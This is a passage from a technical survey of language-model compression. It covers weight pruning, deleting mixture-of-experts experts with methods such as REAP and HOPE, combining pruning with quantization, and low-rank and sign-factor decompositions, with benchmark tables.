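Unstructured pruning can set any weight in a matrix to zero. Semi-structured pruning also removes individual weights, but it must remove a fixed number from every small group, such as two of every four neighbors. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros that follow such a pattern, which makes the model faster. Structured pruning deletes whole components, such as matrix rows, layers or experts, and leaves a smaller ordinary model.

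Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero. The zeros save space only if the file leaves them out, and then it needs a record of where the remaining weights belong. If a share s of the weights remains, each takes b bits, and the record costs m bits per original weight, then

$$\text{bits per original weight} = s \cdot b + m$$

The simplest record is a map with one bit per original weight, 1 for kept and 0 for deleted. At 50 percent sparsity with 4-bit weights, the total is

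$$0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

Deleting half the weights therefore shrinks a 4-bit file by only a quarter. At higher sparsity, the map is mostly zeros and a lossless coder can compress it. The smallest average size it can reach is the entropy

$$m = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

The table gives the resulting bits per original weight, without scales.

| Sparsity | Map alone | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 2-bit weights |
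|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 7.37 | 2.57 | 1.77 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 5.68 | 2.08 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 3.92 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.07 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

With 2-bit weights, 50 percent sparsity saves nothing at all, because the map takes up all the space that the deleted weights free.

A fixed pattern makes the record cheaper, since there are fewer possibilities to tell apart. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support a format called paired 4:8, which divides every eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, add up its cost. Each group of eight has four remaining weights of 4 bits and a 4-bit label for the pattern, and every 32 original weights share an 8-bit scale:

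$$\frac{4 \times 4}{8} + \frac{4}{8} + \frac{8}{32} = 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 \text{ bits}$$

There are six ways to choose two pairs out of four, so the label needs only log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Packing the file tightly for transfer could bring the total down to about 2.57. The format's disadvantage is that an important weight can stay only if its neighbor stays too, and the two together must beat the other pairs in the group.

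### How much sparsity a model tolerates

The crudest method deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a common alternative, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT deletes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the loss, as GPTQ does when it rounds weights.

*The Unseen Frontier* (2025) compares such methods on Llama-2 13B, which averages 59.7 on seven standard tests before pruning. At 50 percent sparsity, the average is 51.1 after deleting the smallest weights, 55.8 with Wanda, 56.3 with SparseGPT and 57.7 with L-ADMM, the best method at that level. With L-ADMM, the average falls to 52.5 at 60 percent sparsity, 44.2 at 70 percent and 35.8 at 80 percent. Random guessing would give about 36, so at 80 percent the model does no better than chance on these tests.

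These scores make unstructured pruning look like a poor way to reach small sizes. A copy with 60 percent sparsity and 4-bit weights would take about 2.6 bits per weight, and pruning alone lowers its score by 12 percent. GSQ kept 96 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's average score at 2.13 bits per weight, although that was a larger model on a different set of tests.

Pruning harms reasoning models more, but much of the damage depends on the sample text used. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) used SparseGPT to prune Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The sample text was either ordinary web text or mathematics problems followed by the model's own reasoning. The table gives MATH-500 scores.

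| Sparsity | 1.5 billion parameters, web text | 1.5 billion, own reasoning | 7 billion, web text | 7 billion, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| 30% | 76.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| 40% | 65.8 | 77.4 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| 50% | 35.6 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 90.0 |

A reasoning model mostly reads text it has just written, and web text poorly represents the inputs its layers receive then. Pruning with the problems but not the reasoning helped only partly, and the larger model scored 81.2 at 50 percent sparsity. Pruning with web text also made the larger model wordier, so the full test took 135 minutes, compared with 23 for the original and 35 for the copy pruned with its own reasoning.

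Beyond 50 percent sparsity, the main problem is unfinished answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned some of the same models, also using reasoning traces as sample text, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. On harder MATH-500 problems that the original 7-billion-parameter model had solved, raising the sparsity from 50 to 60 percent reduced the pruned model's accuracy from 92 to 78 percent. The share of unfinished answers rose from 4 to 17 percent, while the share of wrong final answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. The 14-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

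At 60 percent sparsity, about 40 percent of the unfinished answers already contained the correct result, typically after only 2,000 tokens. The model then kept repeating itself. Nguyen and colleagues let the models continue from a point where the answer was already clear, and counted paragraphs that largely repeated an earlier one. A repeated paragraph led to another about 3 percent of the time in the original 7-billion-parameter model and around 30 percent of the time in the pruned copies.

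Raising the token limit hardly improves accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, a limit of 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5 to 12.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model at 50 percent sparsity, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. Pushing the model toward stopping does help. Nguyen and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors when it was about to finish and when it was about to loop, then added that difference to its internal vectors as it ran. This raised accuracy across six models without any retraining, and the extra vectors add practically nothing to the payload.

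The fix has limits, because at 70 percent sparsity the model also fails to predict where its reasoning should end. Nguyen and colleagues ran the pruned 7-billion-parameter models on the original model's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems. At the point where the original had ended its reasoning, the 60 percent sparse copy assigned a 92 percent probability to ending it, compared with 4 percent for the 70 percent sparse copy.

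### Deleting whole experts

Experts hold nearly all the weights of a large MoE model. An engineer can delete an expert by removing its matrices and its row in the router. The file then doesn't need a record of which weights are missing, so deleting half the experts halves the space they take.

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduced REAP, the method that most later work builds on or competes with.

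1. Run sample text through the model. For every token, record which experts the router chose, the weight it gave each one, and the size of each expert's output.
2. For each expert, multiply the router weight by the output size and average the result over the tokens that used the expert.
3. In every layer, delete the experts with the lowest averages.
4. When the model runs, let the router choose among the remaining experts and rescale their weights to add up to 1.

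In symbols, the score of expert j is

$$S_j = \operatorname{mean}\big(\lVert f_j(x)\rVert \cdot g_j(x)\big) \quad \text{over all tokens } x \text{ that used expert } j,$$

where g is the router weight and f is the expert's output.

REAP averages an expert's score over only the tokens the router sends to it, so that rarely used specialists can be kept. Suppose one expert acts on 10 percent of tokens with a typical router weight of 0.1 and an output of size 2, and another acts on 0.5 percent of tokens with a weight of 0.4 and an output of size 3. Multiplying weight by output size gives scores of 0.2 and 1.2. REAP would therefore delete the first expert, which is used more often but contributes less each time. A rule that counted how often the router picks each expert would delete the second.

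For example, suppose a router gives its top three experts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and would have given the next one 0.1 on the same scale. If the 0.3 expert is deleted, the fourth takes its place, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 changes them from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The layer's output changes only for tokens that would have used the deleted expert.

An alternative is to merge similar experts by averaging their weights. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging causes an error that no choice of average can remove. If the router normally divides its weight between experts i and j in a ratio r that varies from token to token, a merged expert has to fix that ratio. Treating the experts as linear, the error is about

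$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\big]\cdot \operatorname{Var}(r)\cdot \mathbb{E}\lVert f_i - f_j\rVert^2$$

The error from merging two experts disappears only if the router always mixes them in the same ratio or the two experts do the same thing. In tests on Qwen3-30B with the number of experts halved, the merging method HC-SMoE scored 54.2 on multiple-choice questions, against 50.3 for the pruning method REAP and 72.1 for the original model. On code, the original scored 55.8, the merged model 36.4 and the REAP model 54.1. Earlier studies that favored merging had relied on perplexity and multiple-choice tests.

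REAP also works on very large models. The table shows its results on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, a predecessor of Kimi-K2.5.

| Model and share of experts deleted | Short programs | SWE-bench Verified | Tool use, all tests | Tool use over several turns | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, none | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
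| Qwen3-Coder, 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2, none | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-K2, 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| Kimi-K2, 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 16.4 | 64.3 |

With half its experts removed, Kimi-K2 still programs as well as before, but its score on conversations with tools falls by more than half. The specialized coding model loses less on tasks other than programming. Performance depends heavily on which experts are removed. When Lasby and colleagues instead deleted the least-used quarter of Kimi-K2's experts, it solved no SWE-bench tasks.

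The choice of sample text matters too. Several of the smaller models pruned using general web text could no longer write coherent code and scored zero. An expert that matters for programming may do little when the model reads web pages, so REAP gives it a low score and deletes it.

### Experts that work together

REAP scores each expert separately, although the router always combines several. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, take these combinations into account. For a single token, they bound the squared error from deleting a set of experts by a multiple of

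$$Z = \Big(\sum_{j\ \text{deleted and chosen}} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert_2\Big)^2$$

Suppose two experts each contribute 0.2 to the output for any token they act on. If they act on different tokens, deleting both adds a squared error of 0.04 for each token, or 0.08 in total. If they act on the same token, the squared error is (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16, which is twice as large. It is therefore better to delete experts that rarely act on the same token.

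Their method, HOPE, records the average product of contributions for every pair of experts that act on the same token, and puts these averages in a matrix F. In each layer, it then looks for the set of deletions that minimizes

$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,F_{ij}$$

where p is 1 for a deleted expert and 0 for the others. If F contained only the diagonal terms, which describe single experts, the choice would be almost the same as REAP's. In practice, the terms for pairs are on average a third as large as the diagonal ones. HOPE takes only about 7 percent longer to run than REAP.

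Tseng and colleagues tested the methods on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software engineering tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after deleting half the experts, using sample text from either coding exercises or agent sessions. The "total output" rule adds up the sizes of an expert's outputs over all the tokens routed to it.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B, exercises | Qwen3.5-35B, sessions | Qwen3.5-122B, exercises | Qwen3.5-122B, sessions | GLM-4.5-Air, exercises | GLM-4.5-Air, sessions |
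|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 41.8 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| HOPE | 42.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| REAP | 36.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 26.9 | 28.7 |
| Total output | 40.6 | 36.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 20.9 | 26.1 |
| Frequency of use | 34.1 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

HOPE keeps at least 97 percent of the original score on all three models when the sample text consists of agent sessions. This is stronger evidence than results on short programs, because the tasks are long and the model must use tools. But the sample sessions came from a related benchmark, so the deleted experts were those least useful for this particular kind of work. HOPE beats REAP in every column, but the simpler total-output rule beats both on the 122-billion-parameter model.

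Qwen3.5-35B, pruned with HOPE on agent sessions, got worse at other tasks. It still solved 92 percent of a set of grade-school word problems, but its score fell from 64 to 53 on LiveCodeBench and from 65 to 43 on MMLU. Some of the general scores are unreliable. The unpruned 122-billion-parameter model scored only 27 on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so its answers must have been scored incorrectly.

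*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) also considers experts in combination. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to estimate how much each expert adds to the groups that the router actually forms. Zhang reports competitive accuracy on three smaller models after deleting 20 and 40 percent of the experts, choosing the experts separately for each task.

### Three compressed copies of Kimi-K2.5

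Lee and colleagues compared expert pruning, 2-bit quantization and the paired 4:8 format on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released with 4-bit experts in a file of about 595 GB. The model has 60 MoE layers with 384 experts each, and each expert has 44 million weights, for a total of 1,015 billion expert weights. At 4.5 bits per weight, including scales, the experts take up 571 GB. The remaining 24 GB holds the rest of the model, which none of the three methods changed.

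The pruned copy drops half the experts and keeps the rest in their original 4-bit form, so it uses 4.5 / 2 = 2.25 bits per original expert weight. The file sizes in the table follow from these numbers.

| Copy of Kimi-K2.5 | Bits per original expert weight | File size | Average on six general tests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4.50 | 595 GB | 82.4 | 100% |
| Half the experts deleted with REAP | 2.25 | 310 GB | 80.8 | 98.0% |
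| All experts at 2 bits with GSQ | 2.13 | 294 GB | 77.7 | 94.2% |
| Paired 4:8, 4-bit | 2.75 | 373 GB | 79.2 | 96.1% |

On these tests, deleting experts is the best of the three methods. The pruned copy is 63 GB smaller than the sparse one and scores higher. It is 16 GB larger than the 2-bit copy, but its score drops about a third as much.

The sparse copy is at a disadvantage here because Lee and colleagues also rounded its experts' inputs to 4 bits for speed, while the other two copies use 16-bit inputs.

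Five of the six general tests are multiple-choice, and the sixth is a set of grade-school word problems. Lee and colleagues also gave the sparse copy three harder tests that involve long reasoning. It nearly matched the original on MATH-500 (96.3 against 96.4) but fell from 95.7 to 84.7 on the 2025 AIME and from 89.5 to 76.5 on GPQA-Diamond. Across the three, it kept an average of 91.4 percent of the original's performance, a loss about twice as large as on the general tests.

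They did not run the pruned and 2-bit copies on the harder tests, which could easily change the ranking, and the general tests don't show how well those copies reason. In the GSQ tests, a 2-bit version kept most of its reasoning and coding ability, and Kimi-K2 kept its programming skills after losing half its experts. But that pruned Kimi-K2 also lost 18 percent of its multiple-choice score, while the pruned Kimi-K2.5 lost 2 percent of its general score. Lasby and colleagues used code and tool-use data to choose which experts to remove from Kimi-K2, while Lee and colleagues used a broad mixture of web text and reasoning traces for Kimi-K2.5. The benchmarks differ too, but the gap suggests that a pruned copy does well mainly on what its sample text covered.

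### A copy that only writes code

This can help someone who wants a model for a single purpose. Jha pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with REAP, using sample text that was 70 percent code and agent sessions and 30 percent general conversation. The table shows the percentage of short programming problems the model solved on its first attempt, and its perplexity on code and on general chat.

| Experts kept | Parameters | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general |
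|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 89.0 | 77.2 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 27.0 billion | 89.0 | 75.9 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 19.0 billion | 89.6 | 72.8 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 86.0 | 73.3 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 78.7 | 65.9 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half its experts removed, the model does as well as the original on HumanEval+, but its perplexity on general text more than doubles. Perplexity can rank damaged models wrongly, as with Jha's randomly pruned model, but an increase this large probably reflects real damage.

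Even in coding, the half-size model loses some ability. On MBPP+, which has more than twice as many problems, it scores 4.5 points lower than the original, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Jha suggests that MBPP+ covers a wider range of tasks and so depends on more of the experts. Neither test covers work on a large code base.

No single rule for choosing which experts to delete worked best on both models Jha tried. The next table gives HumanEval+ scores with half the experts deleted. "Router weight" ranks experts by the total weight the router gives them, and "output size" is REAP without the router weight.

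| Rule for keeping experts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| REAP | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Router weight | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Output size | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Most specific to code | 20.1 | 64.0 |

REAP is best on the Qwen model but loses 16.5 points on Gemma, where ranking experts by router weight does nearly as well as the original model. At 25 percent of experts, the Qwen model collapses with router-weight ranking, and the Gemma model solves nothing with REAP. Jha has no explanation for the reversal. A failed attempt to prune a model is therefore weak evidence for setting a size limit, because a different rule might succeed. Trying several rules takes little extra compute, since one pass over the sample text collects the data for all of them.

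The last row of the table comes from Jha's own idea of keeping the experts that are much more active on code than on general text. It nearly destroyed the Qwen model. Experts that are equally active on everything seem to do work that any output needs, such as syntax and formatting.

Better selection did not restore the smallest version's performance either. When Jha chose experts using answers the original model had written, the score with a quarter of the experts rose from 78.7 to 81.7. Also protecting the experts most active on general text raised it to 82.9. The problems this version failed had relied on the deleted experts only slightly more than the problems it solved had, so the damage seems to come from a general loss of capacity rather than the loss of a few crucial experts.

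### Pruning or quantization at the same size

An engineer who wants a 13 GB copy of this model can delete half the experts and round the rest lightly, or keep all the experts and round them heavily. Jha tested both:

| Copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | File size | Bits per original parameter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts, 4-bit | 11.4 GB | 2.5 | 90.2 | 72.0 |
| All experts, 2-bit (IQ2_M) | 13.0 GB | 2.9 | 89.6 | 73.0 |
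| Half the experts, 5-bit | 13.3 GB | 3.0 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| All experts, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 13.5 GB | 3.0 | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| All experts, 3-bit | 17.1 GB | 3.8 | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| Half the experts, 8-bit | 19.8 GB | 4.4 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| All experts, 4-bit | 22.3 GB | 5.0 | 88.4 | 75.9 |

Jha concludes that quantization is better if a 3-bit file fits, and that pruning is better at smaller sizes. The 3-bit file is smaller than the pruned 8-bit file and scores 4.8 points higher on MBPP+. At about 13 GB, the pruned 5-bit file scores 6.7 points higher than the Q2_K file on HumanEval+. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

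The case for pruning below 3 bits is weaker than the case for quantization above it. The pruned 5-bit file clearly beats only one of the two 2-bit files. Its lead over the other, the slightly smaller IQ2_M, is about two points on each test, which is within the noise. IQ2_M also caught up with the 8-bit original after one round of feedback on failed programs. Both 2-bit files come from a standard public release. Methods that retrain the rounded weights, such as ThinkBit and OnQ, do much better than plain rounding at two bits, so quantization might stay ahead at smaller sizes with them.

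Deeper pruning doesn't avoid this. The version that keeps 37.5 percent of the experts, chosen using the model's own answers, takes more memory than the IQ2_M file and scores 83.5 on HumanEval+, six points lower.

### Combining the two

The savings from unstructured pruning and rounding don't fully multiply, because the file must also store a map of which weights remain. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 divides the file size by 4, but deleting half the weights divides it by less than 2. Together, they leave an average of 3 bits per original weight, 2 for the remaining weights and 1 for the map, so the file shrinks by a factor of 16 / 3 ≈ 5.3, not 8. The fewer bits each weight takes, the larger the map's share of the file.

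Deleting whole experts requires no map of the remaining weights, so the size reductions from deletion and rounding multiply. The losses are harder to predict, because pruning removes weights that might have helped to cancel rounding errors, and rounding changes how much each remaining weight contributes. Methods that treat the steps separately can do badly. On Kimi-K2.5, 4-bit rounding alone kept 99.4 percent of the general score. When Lee and colleagues pruned the model to the paired 4:8 pattern with SparseGPT and then rounded the remaining weights to the same 4-bit format with GPTQ, it kept 89.7 percent.

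Their own method starts from that result and improves the pattern and the rounded values together. Each group of eight begins as a blend of the six possible patterns, and gradient descent gradually settles on one, as in GSQ's search for 2-bit codes. This raised recovery to 96.1 percent at the same size, but it used far more sample text and took about 28 hours on eight Nvidia B200 processors, so some of the gain comes from the extra computation. With JSQ, another method for combining the two steps, the model did not finish 88 percent of its AIME answers.

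The order of pruning and quantization also matters. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the step that disturbs the model less should come first, and its experiments on language and vision models support this. The more the two steps differ in how much they disturb the model, the more the right order helps. Light pruning should therefore come before 2-bit rounding.

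An engineer can store the less important experts in fewer bits instead of deleting them. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own bit width. It proves for a simplified model that experts which have learned rare but important features produce weaker outputs and are the most sensitive to rounding. An engineer can recognize these experts because training changes the length of their router vectors least. Giving them more bits than the others kept accuracy high at an average of less than 3 bits on models such as Mixtral.

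Mild rounding after expert pruning seems to do little damage. Jha's half-size Qwen model scores about the same at 4 and 5 bits as at 8. The effect of rounding to 2 bits matters most for very large models. Deleting half of Kimi-K2.5's experts and rounding the rest to 2.13 bits would shrink the file to about 160 GB. Multiplying the separate recoveries of 98.0 and 94.2 percent suggests that the model would keep 92 percent of its general score, but Lee and colleagues did not test this combination, and their results with sparse weights show that multiplying recoveries can overestimate the combined score.

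## Low-rank factorization of models and of differences between models

Low-rank factorization stores a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. When used to shrink a whole model, it does far more damage than rounding the weights to reach the same file size. It does better when the two factors hold only plus and minus signs, which can bring the matrices below one bit per weight, although the main tests of these models do not include hard reasoning. It is most effective on the difference between a fine-tuned model and the public model it came from. That difference can often be stored in megabytes, and in one experiment a 26-byte difference greatly improved performance in mathematics.

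### Rank and the break-even point

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are enough to rebuild all the others. In this matrix every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 and six numbers can replace nine:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\2&4&6\\3&6&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

In general, a matrix with m rows, n columns and rank r is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) gives the share of numbers left to store:

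$$\frac{r(m+n)}{mn}$$

Factoring an m × n matrix at rank r reduces the number of parameters only if r is less than mn/(m + n). For a square matrix the limit is half the width, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs a rank below 2,048. For a 4,096 × 14,336 feed-forward matrix, the rank can be at most 3,185.

Trained weight matrices have close to full rank, so an engineer has to approximate them. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

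$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

The u's and v's are vectors of length 1. The singular values σ give the size of each term, and the terms run from largest to smallest. Keeping the first r terms gives the closest matrix of rank r, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out.

Because of the break-even rule, even small savings require a large cut in rank. Storing 20 percent fewer numbers for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires reducing the rank to 1,638, which drops 60 percent of the terms. Halving the storage requires dropping three quarters of them.

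The file can be made slightly smaller if it only needs to be moved. In a matrix of rank r, r well-chosen rows can be combined to produce the other m − r, so it is enough to store those r rows and the coefficients for combining them. That takes r(m + n − r) numbers, or 64 percent of the original in the example instead of 80. Published results count both factors in full, and so do the sizes below.

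### Why weight matrices resist truncation

*SMoA* (2026), drawing on measurements by Staats and colleagues, describes a long tail in which a substantial part of the singular values stays well above numerical noise. Truncation therefore causes more error than it would if the values fell to almost nothing after the first few hundred.

Truncation loses a lot when a matrix's singular values have a long tail, as they do in a large square matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. The top 40 percent of that matrix's singular values account for 81 percent of its squared size. Keeping only those values means storing 20 percent fewer numbers, with an error of 19 percent. Sukthanker and Cameron calculate that rounding the same random numbers to two bits gives an error of 14.6 percent. Rounding such a matrix from 16 bits to about 2 therefore does less harm than truncating it to save a fifth of the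 space.

Trained matrices are not random, so truncation works somewhat better on them than on random matrices. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of three language models with those of random matrices. The query matrices, which help determine which tokens the model attends to, differ from random ones more than the attention-output matrices do. But removing the small singular values can raise perplexity, especially after fine-tuning.

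The fraction of a matrix that truncation preserves is also a poor guide to how much of the model's ability survives. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that, in models that had learned algorithms, truncating the trained matrices to rank 50 kept about 88 percent of the squared size of the change made by training, yet the models performed no better than chance. They began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100.

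### Weighting the error by the layer's inputs

Plain SVD keeps the matrix as close as possible to the original, but the goal is to preserve the layer's output. GPTQ also aims to preserve the output when it rounds weights. ASVD (2023) multiplies each column of the matrix by the typical size of its input before the decomposition and divides it out afterwards. This protects the columns with large inputs, but the size of a singular value does not match the output error caused by dropping it. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which dropping a singular value of 0.1 causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of only 0.7.

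Their own method restores the match.

1. Run sample text through the model, record the layer's inputs X, and compute H = XXᵀ, the matrix that GPTQ also uses.
2. Find a triangular matrix S with SSᵀ = H.
3. Decompose WS instead of W, and drop the smallest singular values.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of S to get the compressed matrix W′.

This works because

$$\lVert (W-W')X\rVert_F = \lVert (W-W')S\rVert_F$$

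The left side is the output error, and the right side is the error that truncating WS minimizes. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for LLaMA-7B, whose original perplexity is 5.68.

| Share of numbers removed | Plain SVD | ASVD | SVD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,061 | 11.14 | 7.94 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 1,407 | 13.11 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 57,057 | 42.30 |

Plain truncation destroys the model at the first step. SVD-LLM leaves it working at 20 percent and badly damaged at 60.

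Later methods refine two parts of this procedure. One is how to divide the available rank among the matrices. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-LLM V2*, set a separate compression ratio for each matrix from its predicted error. The other is what counts as an error. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, minimize

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(G\,(W-W')\,H\,(W-W')^\top\right)$$

The matrix G records which of the layer's outputs most affect the model's predictions. The method measures this effect by having a compressed model write text and comparing its predictions with the original's at every token. It then searches for a good division of rank among the matrices by moving small amounts from one to another, testing 16 variants per round for 100 rounds and keeping the best.

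### Comparison with quantization

Even this method loses a great deal. The next table gives Tang and colleagues' results after removing 20 percent of the numbers.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | HumanEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7 → 8.4 | 86.0 → 9.1 | 74.9 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.2 → 30.3 | 87.0 → 44.4 | 78.8 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.0 → 63.1 | 91.5 → 62.2 | 81.0 → 64.2 |
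| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.2 → 63.0 | 83.5 → 68.4 | 82.4 → 63.5 |

Lossless coding saves more than 20 percent without changing any weights. Rounding does even better. The compressed Qwen3-8B takes about 13.6 GB if its embedding matrix and output head are left unchanged. The two-bit copy that Zheng and colleagues made with OnQ takes about a third of that and keeps 98 percent of the original's GSM8K score. The two groups ran the test differently, but that cannot explain a gap this large.

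The gap between low-rank factorization and quantization is wider when the compressed models are the same size. A factorization that keeps 20 percent of the numbers at 16 bits each takes 3.2 bits per original weight. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports a perplexity of 854 for LLaMA-7B at this size with SVD-LLM's weighting. *NanoQuant* (Chong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.60 for Llama-2-7B, a successor with the same number of parameters, when one of the quantization methods tested reduces it to 3.25 bits per weight.

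An engineer could also truncate a little and then round the factors. Keeping 80 percent of the numbers at 4 bits each again comes to 3.2 bits per original weight. But ordinary 3-bit rounding lowers Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by less than a point, while truncation alone eliminates nearly the whole score.

Some published results look better than this because they include savings from storing some numbers in fewer bits. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA-7B with 40 percent of the parameters removed. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.24 for the same method and budget when every number had to stay at its original precision, and notes that several papers count these storage savings as part of the low-rank result.

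Shao and colleagues tested five low-rank methods under the same rules and found that none was consistently best. With 80 percent of the parameters kept, ASVD did best on Qwen3-8B-Base but worst on Llama-3.1-8B. Average scores on multiple-choice tests also hid much of the damage. ASVD lowered the Qwen model's average on seven of these tests from 70.4 to 64.1, but its score on the mathematics part of MMLU fell from 72.9 to 46.0. In one comparison on web text, structured pruning did better than all five methods. With 60 percent of Llama-3.1-8B left, the pruned model had a perplexity of 34.85 and the best low-rank copy 51.82, compared with 9.10 for the original.

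Larger models tolerate truncation better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, plain SVD at a 20 percent cut gave a perplexity of 20,061 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 11.27 for the 65-billion-parameter one. None of these studies tested a model larger than about 70 billion parameters, so the losses in a trillion-parameter model could be much smaller.

A copy with a narrow purpose can also tolerate far stronger compression. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B still solved about 27 percent of GSM8K problems after a 16-fold reduction, equivalent to one bit per weight. The best competing low-rank method solved 9 percent. Meta reported only about 15 percent for the uncompressed model, so this copy must have had extra training in mathematics. Its score is therefore evidence about a small specialist model that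 is weak by current standards.

Low-rank factors are more useful as a supplement to rounding. An engineer rounds a matrix to 4 bits, then adds the product of two thin matrices to correct the largest errors. According to *LoRaQ* (2026), an earlier method called SVDQuant uses a rank-32 correction stored in 16-bit numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this correction adds a quarter of a bit per weight. *LoRaQ* also rounds the correction, which at 4 bits allows rank 128 in the same space. It finds that the gain from the higher rank outweighs the loss of precision.

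### Factors made of signs

Low-rank factorization is inefficient with 16-bit factors because each term takes so much space to store. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a budget of one bit per weight is 2.1 MB, which allows rank 128 with 16-bit factors or a rank of about 2,000 with factors that contain only plus and minus ones.

NanoQuant uses such factors, in nearly the same form as the AF1 method. It replaces each weight matrix in the model's layers with

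$$W \approx \operatorname{diag}(s_1)\; U V^\top \operatorname{diag}(s_2)$$

U is an m × r matrix of signs, V is an n × r matrix of signs, and s₁ and s₂ hold one 16-bit scale for each row and each column of W. The signs take r(m + n) bits and the scales 16(m + n), so the cost is

$$\text{bits per weight} = \frac{(r+16)(m+n)}{mn}$$

For m = n = 4,096, this simplifies to (r + 16)/2,048 bits per weight. The rank is then 2,032 at one bit per weight, about 1,622 at 0.8 bits, and about 1,110 at 0.55 bits.

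Finding good signs is a hard combinatorial problem, and Chong and colleagues approach it gradually. They work block by block, first adjusting the remaining uncompressed weights in each block to make up for errors in earlier blocks. They then look for two ordinary factors whose product is close to W, while a growing penalty pulls each factor toward a pattern of signs and scales. Next, they tune the whole block, and signs can still flip during this step. At the end they retrain only the scales, much as ThinkBit does.

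For Qwen3-8B, the search for factors alone gave a perplexity of 206. Adding both rounds of tuning within each block reduced it to 13.6, and retraining the scales then lowered it to 12.5.

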